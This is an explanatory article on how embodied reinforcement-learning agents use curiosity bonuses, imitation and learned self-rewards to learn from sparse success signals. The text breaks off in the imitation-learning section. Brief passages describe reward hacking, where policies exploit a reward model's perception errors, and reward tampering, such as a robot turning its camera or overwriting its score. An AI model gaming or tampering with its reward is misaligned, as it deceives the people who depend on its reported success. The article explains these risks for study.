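# Curiosity, Imitation and Self-Reward in Embodied Agents: How an Agent Might Decide When to Explore, Copy or Reward Itself

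## Three sources of a learning signal

An embodied agent, meaning a robot or a simulated body, may succeed at its task too rarely to learn much from success. Curiosity, imitation and self-reward are three ways to give it something else to learn from. All three supplement reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Researchers disagree about which of the three should take priority and how much of that choice an agent should make for itself.

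### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A robot arm in front of a cabinet is told to open the middle drawer. The state is everything about the arm and cabinet at a given moment that affects what happens next, including the joint angles and the position of each drawer. A real robot sees only part of the state, through its cameras and joint sensors. When the arm takes an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, the state changes with some randomness because the gripper may slip. The policy is the rule that picks the next action, usually a neural network that turns images and joint readings into motor commands. A rollout is one execution of the policy from start to finish.

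After each action the arm receives a reward. The task reward (many papers call it extrinsic reward) is reward that comes from outside the agent, for the task. The intended goal is what the designers actually want, here an open middle drawer and an undamaged cabinet. The task reward is only a number, and it may not match how well the arm achieves the intended goal.

*Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for real robots from a few demonstrations, gives the standard formal statement. A task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that is above 0 and at most 1. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

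G = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … ]

The E stands for an average over all random outcomes. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the return, and the same reward at step 200 adds about 0.13, so a policy that opens the drawer quickly earns a higher return than one that opens it slowly. To find such a policy, the arm has to try actions whose results are still unknown (exploration) and repeat the ones that have worked (exploitation).

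### Why success alone teaches little at first

Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 when the middle drawer is open and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a sparse reward, and it is common on real robots. *BEE* (2026) uses it for plugging in a phone charger, hanging a snack on a rack and putting a bowl on a plate, and ends the rollout as soon as the robot receives a 1.

Such a reward is usefully strict. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) gave a real arm a drawer task in which the wrong drawer earned nothing. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated version in which the middle drawer has to come out at least 54 millimetres. Pulling the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further while the middle one stays shut counts as a separate kind of failure. The simulated arm began with a policy from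 supervised training, which opened the right drawer in 17.2% of rollouts and made the wrong-drawer mistake in 14.1%.

An arm with no prior skill is much worse off. A typical algorithm compares the returns of several rollouts and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. If the arm waves about in front of the cabinet a hundred times and never pulls the right handle, all hundred returns are 0, and the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy. A rollout that ended with the gripper on the handle scores the same as one that ended with the arm pointing at the ceiling. If random movement opened the drawer once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt lasted 48 seconds, the arm would need about five and a half days of continuous movement, on average, to earn its first reward.

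*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) shows in simulation that a sparse reward can teach an agent, but only one that already succeeds occasionally. The experiment trained a vision-language-action model, a large network that maps images and an instruction to robot movements, on five manipulation tasks with a reward only for success. Without any demonstrations of the tasks, the model succeeded in 0% of attempts both before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it raised the rate from 28.2% to 50.4%. On one task, picking up two bottles, the model started at only 1.2% after 100 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning raised that to just 4.3%.

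A task may be learnable even when standard algorithms fail at it. On a simulated task called Unlock, *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) reports zero success for two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and 87.67% success for a method guided by a formal specification of the task.

One fix is to write a denser reward by hand. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated drawer task whose original reward had a distance term, a term for opening the drawer and a bonus for opening it properly. The experimenters set the distance term to zero to make the task sparse. Such rewards need detailed state information, a model of the task or task-specific design, as Asayesh and colleagues point out, so someone would have to repeat the work for another cabinet.

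### Three remedies

The first alternative is a bonus for what is new, which is a form of intrinsic reward, meaning reward that comes from the agent's own learning or experience. In one common form, the arm has a model that predicts what its sensors will register next, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. When the gripper first knocks a handle and the drawer rattles, the prediction is wrong and the bonus is large. After fifty knocks, the prediction is good, the bonus has shrunk, and some other movement, such as pulling, earns a larger bonus. The arm may therefore come across an open drawer long before it would have by chance. However, pure noise, such as static on a television screen, can keep the error and the bonus high forever.

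Demonstrations are another source of a learning signal. A person steers the arm through the task a few times by remote control, and the policy learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. The arm no longer has to discover for itself that it should pull a handle. But copying also has a limit. Asayesh and colleagues point out that the training rewards agreement with the demonstrator's actions, whereas the designers want success, robustness and speed. Reaching high success under varied conditions by copying alone usually takes a broad and costly set of demonstrations.

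The remaining option is a score from the learning system's own models. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, a learned model whose scores serve as reward. It takes in video of the robot and a description of the task in words, and estimates progress at each step on a scale from −100 to 100. A drawer opened two centimetres should score higher than a closed one, so the arm would learn something from nearly every rollout. The weakness is that the scores can be inaccurate. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) warns that wrong estimates of progress can lead a policy to states that look right in the image but are still failures. A policy that settles on such states is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward in use while failing the intended goal.

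Engineers treat these sources as solutions to the same problem. *RARM* (2026), for example, lists demonstrations, human interventions, rewards inferred from expert behaviour and intrinsic motivation as ways to deal with sparse rewards in manipulation tasks.

### The weighted sum

All the signals can go into one reward:

R = a·R(task) + b·R(intrinsic) + c·R(imitation) + d·R(self)

The letters a, b, c and d are weights. With b, c and d at zero, the arm learns from success alone. With a, b and c at zero, Schroeder and colleagues' robots started from random policies and learned 24 of 40 tasks from the model's score alone. *DenseReward* (2026) keeps both a and d above zero on a real arm, so that a completion signal determines what counts as done and a model's progress score provides reward before then.

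In the drawer experiment of Asayesh and colleagues, an imitation policy predicts the next short stretch of movement, and a program converts that prediction into a target position and orientation for the gripper. The arm earns reward for each step that brings it closer to the target. They carefully chose the weights by hand so that a failed rollout could earn at most about two-thirds as much from imitation as it would for success. An arm that follows the demonstrator faithfully but leaves the drawer shut therefore cannot outscore one that opens it. With ten demonstrations and some pretraining on them, the arm mastered the task in about 7,000 steps, compared with roughly 12,000 for the other methods, though each method had only two training runs.

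The weights can also change over time. *SimpleVLA-RL* put all the weight on imitation in the first phase and all of it on the task reward afterwards. Strictly, imitation there is a separate training objective, not a reward, so the formula is partly a notational convenience. It is still useful because it turns the argument about curiosity, copying and self-reward into a specific question of who sets the weights and when. Designers can fix the weights before training, as Asayesh and colleagues did, or schedule changes in advance. The agent can adjust them from its own measurements, or a person can intervene when the agent asks.

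### Three meanings of "rewarding oneself"

An agent with b or d above zero is in some sense rewarding itself, and the phrase hides differences that matter for safety.

A bonus for learning does not measure success at the task. The arm earns it for rattling the top drawer as readily as the middle one, so a large bonus is not evidence that the middle drawer is open. If b is too large, the bonus may distract the arm from the task and keep it rattling drawers.

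An agent's judgement of its own success, which is self-reward in the strict sense, is different because it can be false. A model's score of 90 for the drawer means that the job is nearly done, but if the drawer is in fact shut, the arm will still learn from the score as if it were correct. Schroeder and colleagues report that policies trained on the scores of general-purpose models quickly found behaviours that exploited mistakes in perception. When the gap between the score and the intended goal widens during training, this is called reward drift.

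An agent can also interfere with the source of its reward, which the literature often calls reward tampering. The arm might push the camera until it faces a cabinet whose drawer is already open or, if it has access to the computer, overwrite the score. This is possible only if the agent's actions can affect the equipment or code that produces the reward. The designers of a simulation can rule that out, but the owner of a kitchen robot perhaps cannot. If the arm opens the upper drawer because a reward model mistakes it for the middle one, this is not tampering, because the camera, model and code are unchanged.

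### What a body adds

Simulation lets a robot make many attempts in little time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a four-legged robot that learned to walk on uneven ground in about twenty minutes because thousands of simulated copies practised at once. Physical data take much longer to collect. The same paper reports that 50 people on three continents worked for twelve months to record DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot trajectories containing about 350 hours of interaction. The survey *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that most reinforcement-learning algorithms need millions of interactions. The robot arm in *SLOPE* (2026) took about an hour to complete 15,000 steps, so a million steps would take about 67 hours.

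Learning on hardware can still be quick if rewards are frequent. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a small four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of its own experience. At every step, its reward was the distance it had covered in the right direction, so even a clumsy shuffle earned something. An arm trying to open a shut drawer has no equivalent reward for partial progress.

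Practice also wore holes in that robot's feet, and a leg broke during one experiment. Dust from the wooden floor changed the feet's grip, so the task changed while the robot was learning it. Practicing in simulation avoids the wear but introduces other errors. When Lupu and colleagues transferred simulated policies to the robot, the best one in simulation came sixth on hardware. In earlier trials, some policies had earned high simulated rewards by jittering the feet in a way the real robot could not reproduce.

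The scene also has to be reset between attempts. A simulator can shut the drawer instantly, but at a real cabinet a person has to do it, or the robot needs a second skill. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, gave a home-built arm two policies, one that puts a cube in a tray and one that takes it out, so each sets up the other's next attempt. The placing policy succeeded the first time it ran by itself but failed all five times in the loop, because the arm began each attempt wherever the last had ended. Returning the arm to a fixed pose between attempts solved the problem.

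In a ten-minute pilot session, six of eleven attempts succeeded. Successes took 18 to 40 seconds each, and failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds for which the policies were running. Near the end, the retrieving policy twice stopped a centimetre or two above the cube, and the scheduler chose it again, for up to 48 seconds a try, because its rule ignored the time and other resources used. Telrandhe and Sharma propose adding a term to the weighted sum that subtracts a penalty for an attempt's duration, joint travel and any call for human help from the amount learned. They have not yet run that scheduler on the arm. Their first comparison, between two simpler rules over 51 minutes of robot time, found no significant difference in the share of time lost to failures. The measurements of resource use are still useful, and few other studies record them for each attempt.

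Some mistakes end an agent's practice because it cannot undo them, as when an arm pulls the drawer off its runners. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) isolates this effect by measuring how many rollouts end with the agent permanently trapped. At the benchmark's most irreversible setting, three learners that practised without resets got stuck in nearly every rollout. None got stuck in a version with identical geometry where the same mistakes were reversible. A learner that was reset after each episode almost never got stuck in either version, so results from ordinary simulation are weak evidence about this risk.

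The learning signals have different drawbacks. Exploring out of curiosity uses up attempts, some of which break things. On the block-picking and drawer tasks, Asayesh and colleagues counted fewer early emergency resets when the arm had first trained on demonstrations, which favours copying, at least at the start. But low counts can mislead, since one comparison method also had few early violations, partly because it was slower to engage with the task. Demonstrations also take people's time, which a robot that practises and scores itself is supposed to save.

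### The competing views

Some researchers put curiosity first, arguing that an agent should seek out what it can still learn because the skills it gains will serve tasks nobody has set yet. Others put copying first because a few demonstrations can show an agent what unguided search might never find. Others want the agent to judge its own success, so that practice can continue without a person marking every attempt. Another view sets no fixed order and has the agent choose by measured benefit, such as its learning progress, the recent rate at which its error falls or its competence rises. A more cautious view accepts bonuses only to guide learning, and only in a mathematical form that cannot change which policies are best for the task. The most cautious view is that an unsure agent should defer to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that it can ask to act or advise in its place.

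## The view that curiosity should lead

Researchers who put curiosity first want to avoid writing a new reward for every task. They give the agent a bonus for experience it can learn from and let it practise before anyone sets a task. When a robot arm is later asked to open a drawer, it should already be able to reach, grasp and pull.

Jürgen Schmidhuber developed this idea for reinforcement learning from 1991 on, as Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) recount in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* traces the related idea of rewarding an agent for how fast it learns to Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's work in robotics. Deepak Pathak, Yuri Burda and others later adapted curiosity to large neural networks that learn from images.

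*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review, uses the example of a dishwashing robot to show the trouble with hand-written rewards. Its designer could reward clean dishes per minute, provided none break, and then add terms for glassware, heavy pots, energy and noise. The weights on these terms are arbitrary, and they may be wrong once the owner moves the robot to a student canteen with no delicate glasses. Play is even harder to specify. Hadi (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, a report of a research talk, gives the example of a baby exploring a room. The baby's behaviour has structure, but a rule such as "touch everything equally often" does not produce anything like it.

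The case for letting curiosity lead depends on the empirical claims that a bonus for learning produces useful exploration and that the agent can reuse the results in later tasks. Robohub's *Plan2Explore* describes an agent built on both claims. It explores without a task, learns a model that predicts the outcomes of its actions, and then adapts to specific tasks with less new experience than an untrained agent needs.

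### What each bonus rewards

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state:

bonus = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Some methods use 1/n(s), which falls faster. Counting works in a small maze, but a robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Pseudo-counts avoid this by estimating how common similar images have been.

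Pathak and colleagues' Intrinsic Curiosity Module (2017) is a version of the prediction-error bonus. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, write the bonus as:

bonus = −log p( φ(s′) | φ(s), a )

The action is a, the state after it is s′, and φ is a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers, its features. The probability that the agent's prediction model gave to what happened is p. The bonus is about 0.1 for an outcome with a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. In practice, the bonus is usually the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. The module also trains a network to work out the action from the features before and after it. This training favors features that keep what the arm's movements affect, such as the position of the drawer,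 and leave out irrelevant details, such as clouds outside the window.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a bonus that needs no prediction of the future. One network has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of arbitrary numbers. Another network learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the agent has seen:

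bonus = ‖ f̂(s′) − f(s′) ‖²

The fixed network is f and the learning network is f̂. The error is small for familiar images and large for unfamiliar ones, so it works as a rough measure of novelty. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the smaller the error was on new ones.

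Disagreement uses several prediction models that start from different random weights:

bonus = Var( m₁(s, a), …, m_N(s, a) )

Each m is one model's prediction, and the bonus is the variance among the predictions. Where the agent has little data, the predictions differ, so the bonus is high. Keller and colleagues used three models.

Learning progress rewards improvement. One version, γ-Progress, compares the current model with a delayed copy of itself:

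bonus = log p_new(s′ | s, a) − log p_old(s′ | s, a)

If the delayed copy gives an outcome a probability of 0.4 and the current model gives it 0.8, the bonus is about 0.7. Once both give it 0.8, the bonus is zero. An agent can also use learning progress to choose between exploring and copying.

Adding any of these bonuses to the task reward can change which policy scores best, unless the bonus has a mathematical form that prevents this.

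### The noisy television

Suppose the arm can either practise on the drawer or look at a television that shows random static. Each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and no frame helps predict the next. The arm's model at first predicts 0.9 for every pixel. Its squared error is 0.01 when the pixel is white and 0.81 when it is black, an average of 0.41. The best prediction is 0.5, which always gives an error of 0.25, and further training cannot lower it.

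The table compares the television with the drawer, using invented but plausible numbers for the drawer. Each block is a fixed amount of practice, and progress is the drop in error since the previous block.

| Block | Drawer error | Drawer progress | Television error | Television progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | – | 0.41 | – |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
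| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

From the second block onwards, an agent rewarded for its prediction error gets more reward from the television than from the drawer. By the fourth block it gets five times as much, and it never has a reason to leave. An agent rewarded for its learning progress gets more from the drawer until the fifth block, when neither activity gives any reward and it should look for something else to do.

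A prediction can be wrong for several reasons. Burda and colleagues list a lack of data, randomness in the outcome, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the lack of data is a good reason to explore. Disagreement between models distinguishes a lack of data from randomness fairly well. When the outcome is random, the models all end up predicting 0.5 for each pixel, so the variance between their predictions falls to zero even though they are all still wrong.

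It is less clear whether Random Network Distillation solves the problem. Burda and colleagues argue that it does, because the fixed network always produces the same output for the same image and the learning network can represent that output. But Keller and colleagues group it with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module as a method that gets stuck on unlearnable stimuli. One possible reason is that static almost never repeats an image, so the learning network keeps receiving new inputs.

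A robot driven by prediction error can get stuck on its own movements, even without a television to watch. Hadi describes a demonstration in which a simulated swimmer twitched its joints in place and never approached a nearby ball, because the twitching alone produced enough error to sustain the bonus.

### The cost of estimating learning progress

The table lists true errors, which an agent would have to estimate, so learning progress is a less obvious choice than it appears there. Burda and colleagues object that methods based on improvement tend to need a lot of computation and be hard to scale. γ-Progress, for instance, has to store a second copy of the prediction model and run both copies on every transition.

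Measuring whether practice helps also takes data, and on a physical robot this may be the larger burden. Suppose the arm compares its success rate over its last eight attempts with its rate over the seven before. If success is a coin flip and practice makes no difference, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 400 attempts, which at 48 seconds each is more than five hours for a single skill.

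Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose measuring progress by the size of a change in performance, whether it is an improvement or a decline. An arm whose success rate drops because its gripper has worn out would then return to the skill it needs to relearn, whereas a signed measure would lead it to avoid that skill. But random fluctuations would no longer cancel out. In the coin-flip task, comparing success rates over seven and eight attempts would show about 20 percentage points of "progress" on average where none exists, which brings back a form of the noisy-television problem.

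### Whether people follow learning progress

People seem to manage with rough estimates. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik, Oudeyer and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment to find out whether learners use learning progress when they are free to choose what to study.

The analysis covered 382 adults. On each trial, a participant guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and learned whether the guess was right. The monsters came from four families. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. Another family had an additional, irrelevant feature, and a harder one required combining two features. In the last family the food was random, which made it the equivalent of the noisy television. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants chose which family to work on in each of 250 further trials. The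 researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no learning goal.

Ten and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's choices, in which the appeal of a family was:

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the number of correct guesses in the last 15 trials with that family, and LP is the change between the earlier and later parts of those 15 trials. The model with both terms fitted better than models with only one of them or with random choices. It was the best model for 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the others.

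The average effect of learning progress was small. On a normalised scale, its mean weight was 0.06 in the test group and 0.08 in the other group, with standard deviations of about 0.63 and 0.64. The standard deviations are much larger than the means, which implies that some people moved towards families where their performance was changing while others moved away from them.

Among participants who preferred difficult families, about 64% of those who relied mainly on learning progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who relied mainly on a low success rate. People who only looked for difficulty tended to end up with the random monsters. The group that expected a test spent 37% of its trials on them, although more of its members mastered all three learnable families than in the free group (88 of 196, against 52 of 186). These results fit the theory, but they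 do not show that following learning progress caused the better learning, because Ten and colleagues formed the two subsets from people's own choices and did not assign strategies. The task also offered only four activities and took about an hour.

Other experiments also suggest that learning progress guides exploration, and that novelty influences it separately. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress in it, and chose the next one partly for its expected progress and partly for its novelty. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game.

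### Exploring a game without its score

Video games provided the best-known early evidence that curiosity can replace a task reward. In 2018 Burda and several colleagues published a large-scale study of agents that learned from prediction error alone, with no score from the game. They argued that if the curiosity bonus stops at "game over", the agent has a reason to stay alive. Staying alive is often much of what a game requires, so the designer would have unintentionally built part of the task into the reward.

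Burda and colleagues therefore let the bonus continue past game over when they tested Random Network Distillation on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must find keys and avoid traps, and hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. Even without the score, the agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached 21. It also picked up points, because keys open doors that lead to new images. Its score did not stay high, because the agent stopped interacting with objects once they were familiar. An agent that received both the bonus and the score often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

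Most of these runs used 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of play at 60 frames a second. Burda and colleagues spread that play over 128 simulated copies of the game, which isn't possible with a single robot.

Burda and colleagues' treatment of game over is also hard to transfer to a robot. They argue that the real penalty for dying in a game is having to replay familiar rooms, so an agent facing a tricky jump should be willing to risk it. But a robot that falls down stairs may not be able to try again.

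Danger can itself produce a bonus. In one episode that Burda and colleagues examined, many of the peaks in the bonus came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. They also describe the agent "dancing with skulls", jumping back and forth over a moving skull that would kill it on contact. The agent rarely experiences near-misses, so they probably stay novel for longer than safe movements do. For a household robot, the equivalent might be balancing a glass on the edge of a shelf.

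### Skills that appear and fade

DeepMind's *Is Curiosity All You Need?* tested whether curiosity could teach simulated robots reusable skills. The experiments, which predate 2025, used prediction error as the measure of curiosity for two robots, a JACO arm with a three-fingered gripper and the OP3, a small humanoid with 20 joints. Neither received a task reward. The humanoid learned to walk upright, balance on one foot, sit down safely and catch itself after leaping backwards. The arm learned to pick up and move cubes.

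These skills did not last. As the arm kept lifting the red cube, its model learned to predict the result and the bonus shrank. The policy then switched to behaviour that produced a larger bonus, such as pushing the cube out of the workspace or handling the other cube, and this overwrote the lifting skill. A purely curious agent can therefore learn a useful skill and lose it before its designers need it.

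DeepMind's remedy was to save copies of the policy during training. To test this, the experimenters gave a new learner five randomly chosen saved behaviours and the task of lifting the red cube. It learned about as quickly as one with a hand-designed sequence of rewards for reaching, moving and lifting. This supports the claim about reuse, though the arm had already discovered the test task during free exploration. The skills might help less with a task less like anything it had tried.

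### Comparisons with animals

Animals explore without a programmer's reward, so some researchers use them as a standard for artificial curiosity. In an early comparison, the 2023 study *Neurobehavior of exploring AI agents*, the agent Plan2Explore explored a labyrinth far less efficiently than mice did.

Keller and colleagues chose larval zebrafish, whose transparent bodies let researchers record activity across the whole brain. In the original biological experiment, a fish with its head held in place saw a moving pattern that simulated backward drift. Swimming had no effect on the pattern. The fish tried hard, gave up, rested and tried again, a cycle that biologists call futility-induced passivity.

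The simulated fish had a body of six segments and a bonus called 3M-Progress, short for Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress. It works in stages:

1. The agent swims freely and trains a model of how its movements change what it sees. Keller and colleagues then freeze this model, which serves as a memory of normal conditions.
2. They fix the agent's head in place, and it trains a new model in which swimming achieves nothing.
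3. At each step the agent computes the mismatch ε, the squared difference between the predictions of the two models, and keeps a running average of it, ε̂.
4. The bonus is | ε̂ − ε |, the distance between the current mismatch and its recent average.

The agent earns nothing for staying in one condition for long, because the average adjusts to that condition. It earns more by alternating between active swimming, where the models disagree, and resting, where they agree. The bonus does not disappear as learning continues, because the old model never changes.

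Keller and colleagues compared 3M-Progress with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, Random Network Distillation, disagreement and γ-Progress. Within 10 million steps, the 3M-Progress agent was switching between swimming and rest much as the real fish did. The other agents settled into constant activity or constant passivity. To compare the agents with the brain recordings, they matched each recorded cell to the single most similar unit in the agent's network. On this measure, 3M-Progress accounted for nearly all of the explainable variation in the activity of neurons and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, and clearly outperformed the other bonuses.

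The model's match to the fish's behaviour is stronger evidence than its match to the fish's brain activity. Hadi points out that two underlying patterns account for nearly all the variation in brain activity during this behaviour, which makes that activity easier for a model to predict. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicted about 60% of the neural variation even though it got the behaviour wrong.

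Some of that behaviour also depended on the designers' choices. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI* describes the fish as having no prior training, but the agent formed its memory of normal conditions while learning to swim to a target for a hand-written task reward. Keller and colleagues designed that exercise so that the agent could rest on arrival, and they penalised effort in all their experiments. No one trained the agent on fish data or showed it the cycle of giving up and trying again, but it began with a useful model of swimming that the rival methods did not have.

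A larger comparison gave a different winner. Kutscher and colleagues tested 20 intrinsic rewards in a simulated fruit fly, with no task reward and 50 million decisions of training for each. The best match to real flies was DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which rewards an agent for developing skills that are easy to tell apart:

bonus = log q(z | s) − log π(a | s, z)

The agent receives a skill number z and acts on it. A separate network predicts z from what the fly senses, and q is the probability it gives to the correct z. The formula also uses π, the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, so that less likely actions get a higher reward. The formula does not measure novelty or errors in predicting the world.

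Real flies' brain activity shows signs of a turn 8 to 15 seconds beforehand. Kutscher and colleagues could predict the direction of the turn with 66.5% accuracy from that activity, and with 60.5% accuracy from the fly's movements alone. The figures for DIAYN were 82.1% and 74.7%, which made it more predictable than a fly, but the ratio between the two figures was about the same. NGU, a curiosity method, was closer to the fly on raw accuracy, at 65.4% and 66.3%, but its internal activity predicted turns no better than its movements did. DIAYN also reproduced much of the variation between individual flies, some of which favour left turns and others right. Nine of the 20 methods produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction.

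Every tenth of a second, these agents chose among seven ready-made behaviours, such as going forward, turning left or grooming, so they did not have to discover how to walk. The controllers for these behaviours used recordings of real flies. The experiment shows how an intrinsic reward can organise movements that an agent already has, but it is weaker evidence that such a reward could produce those movements.

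### Intrinsic motivation as the highest objective

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* takes the case for curiosity furthest. The review proposes that an animal drinks so that it can keep moving and exploring, whereas most theories treat exploration as a means of obtaining more food, money or other reward later. One argument for this view is that a single permanent objective avoids an infinite regress. An agent with several separate rewards would need something to decide which of them applies at any moment, and that would need a further goal above it, and so on.

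The review's main candidate is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep the widest possible variety of future actions and states open to it. In simplified notation, the agent maximises:

V = E[ Σ γᵗ ( H(A | sₜ) + β·H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

H is entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable something is. The first H measures the variety of the agent's actions, the second measures the variety of what follows from them, and β sets their relative weight. When β is large and s stands for the agent's knowledge, the objective is close to information seeking. A negative β favours predictable consequences and brings the objective close to empowerment, which rewards an agent for control over its future states.

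The body limits what such an agent will do. A robot with an empty battery or a broken leg can take few actions, so an agent that values variety has a reason to recharge and avoid damage, even without an explicit penalty for failing to do so. This would be an advantage over the game-playing agents that treated death as a minor interruption. But it depends on the agent knowing which states are fatal, and a robot that has never seen a staircase may not know that falling down one could destroy it.

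The review also describes paradoxes in some of these theories. An information-seeker may watch the noisy television forever if it never realises that there is nothing to learn. A variety-seeker may stay at a giant roulette wheel because it offers so many possible bets. An agent that minimises surprise, as under the free energy principle, may settle in a dark room with food and water.

These theories try to explain why animals behave as they do, and the review argues for them mostly from existing findings and simulations. They give less guidance on how to get a robot to do what a person wants, such as opening a drawer. A robot that valued only a varied future would open the middle drawer if that gave it more to do later, but a person's request would give it no further reason to do so.

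## The view that copying should lead

Someone who wants the middle drawer open can steer a robot arm to open it while the robot records what happens. The recording contains both the movements and the result the person wanted, whereas a bonus for learning doesn't specify that result. Researchers who put copying first build on this difference. People can usually describe the behaviour they want, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out, but they have trouble capturing it accurately in a hand-made reward. For example, if the demonstrator never scratches the cabinet, nobody needs to write a penalty for scratching it.

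Copying also spares a robot some dangerous trial and error. The same paper mentions an autonomous helicopter project in which engineers used a pilot's flights to learn how the helicopter responds and to infer a reward. A helicopter that tried random controls would probably crash long before it learned to hover, whereas the pilot's flights are already close to those a good policy would produce.

A demonstration does not fully specify the goal. If the middle drawer has the only brass handle in every recording, the arm may learn to pull brass handles. It also matters what the arm copies. In mimicry, it reproduces the demonstrator's movements, so it may close its gripper on empty air if someone has moved the cabinet. In emulation, it uses its own movements to pursue the demonstrated result, but it needs some way to recognise that result, which brings back the problem of writing a reward.

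### Why small errors compound

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy. It treats each recorded moment as a labelled example, with the camera image and joint readings as the question and the demonstrator's action as the answer. Training looks for the policy with the lowest average error on those examples:

π̂ = the policy π that minimises E[ ℓ(s, π) ], for states s that the expert visits

Here ℓ measures how far the policy's action in state s is from the expert's. The weakness is in the last few words of the formula, because once the arm acts alone, its own actions determine which states come next, and the expert may never have visited them.

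Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. A task lasts T steps, and every step on which the arm does the wrong thing costs 1. In the states that the expert visits, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε.
2. Until its first mistake, the arm is in states the expert would also have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most ε.
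3. After that mistake the arm may be somewhere unfamiliar, where its training is no guide. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong, so a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1.
4. Adding up the steps gives an expected cost of at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which equals εT(T + 1)/2.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit is about 5 wrong steps for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the limit. If the arm could recover from each mistake immediately, the expected numbers of wrong steps would be 0.1 and 0.2.

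The published bound is a little looser:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total expected cost, and π* is the expert's policy. The bound is about twice the sum above because it allows for errors that cluster near the start of the task, where they do the most damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Quadratic growth is still a worst case. An arm that drifts a millimetre from the demonstrated path is probably still near positions it was trained on, especially if the demonstrations varied by a centimetre.

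More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying laps driven by a person. The track floats in space and has no barriers, and the controller kept falling off. Training it on more laps did not improve it, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake.

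### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' answer was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy trains on the recording.
2. The trained policy takes over and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each state the policy reached.
4. These answers join the earlier data, a new policy trains on everything, and the process repeats from step 2.

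The error rate ε now describes states that the learner itself reaches, which improves the guarantee:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

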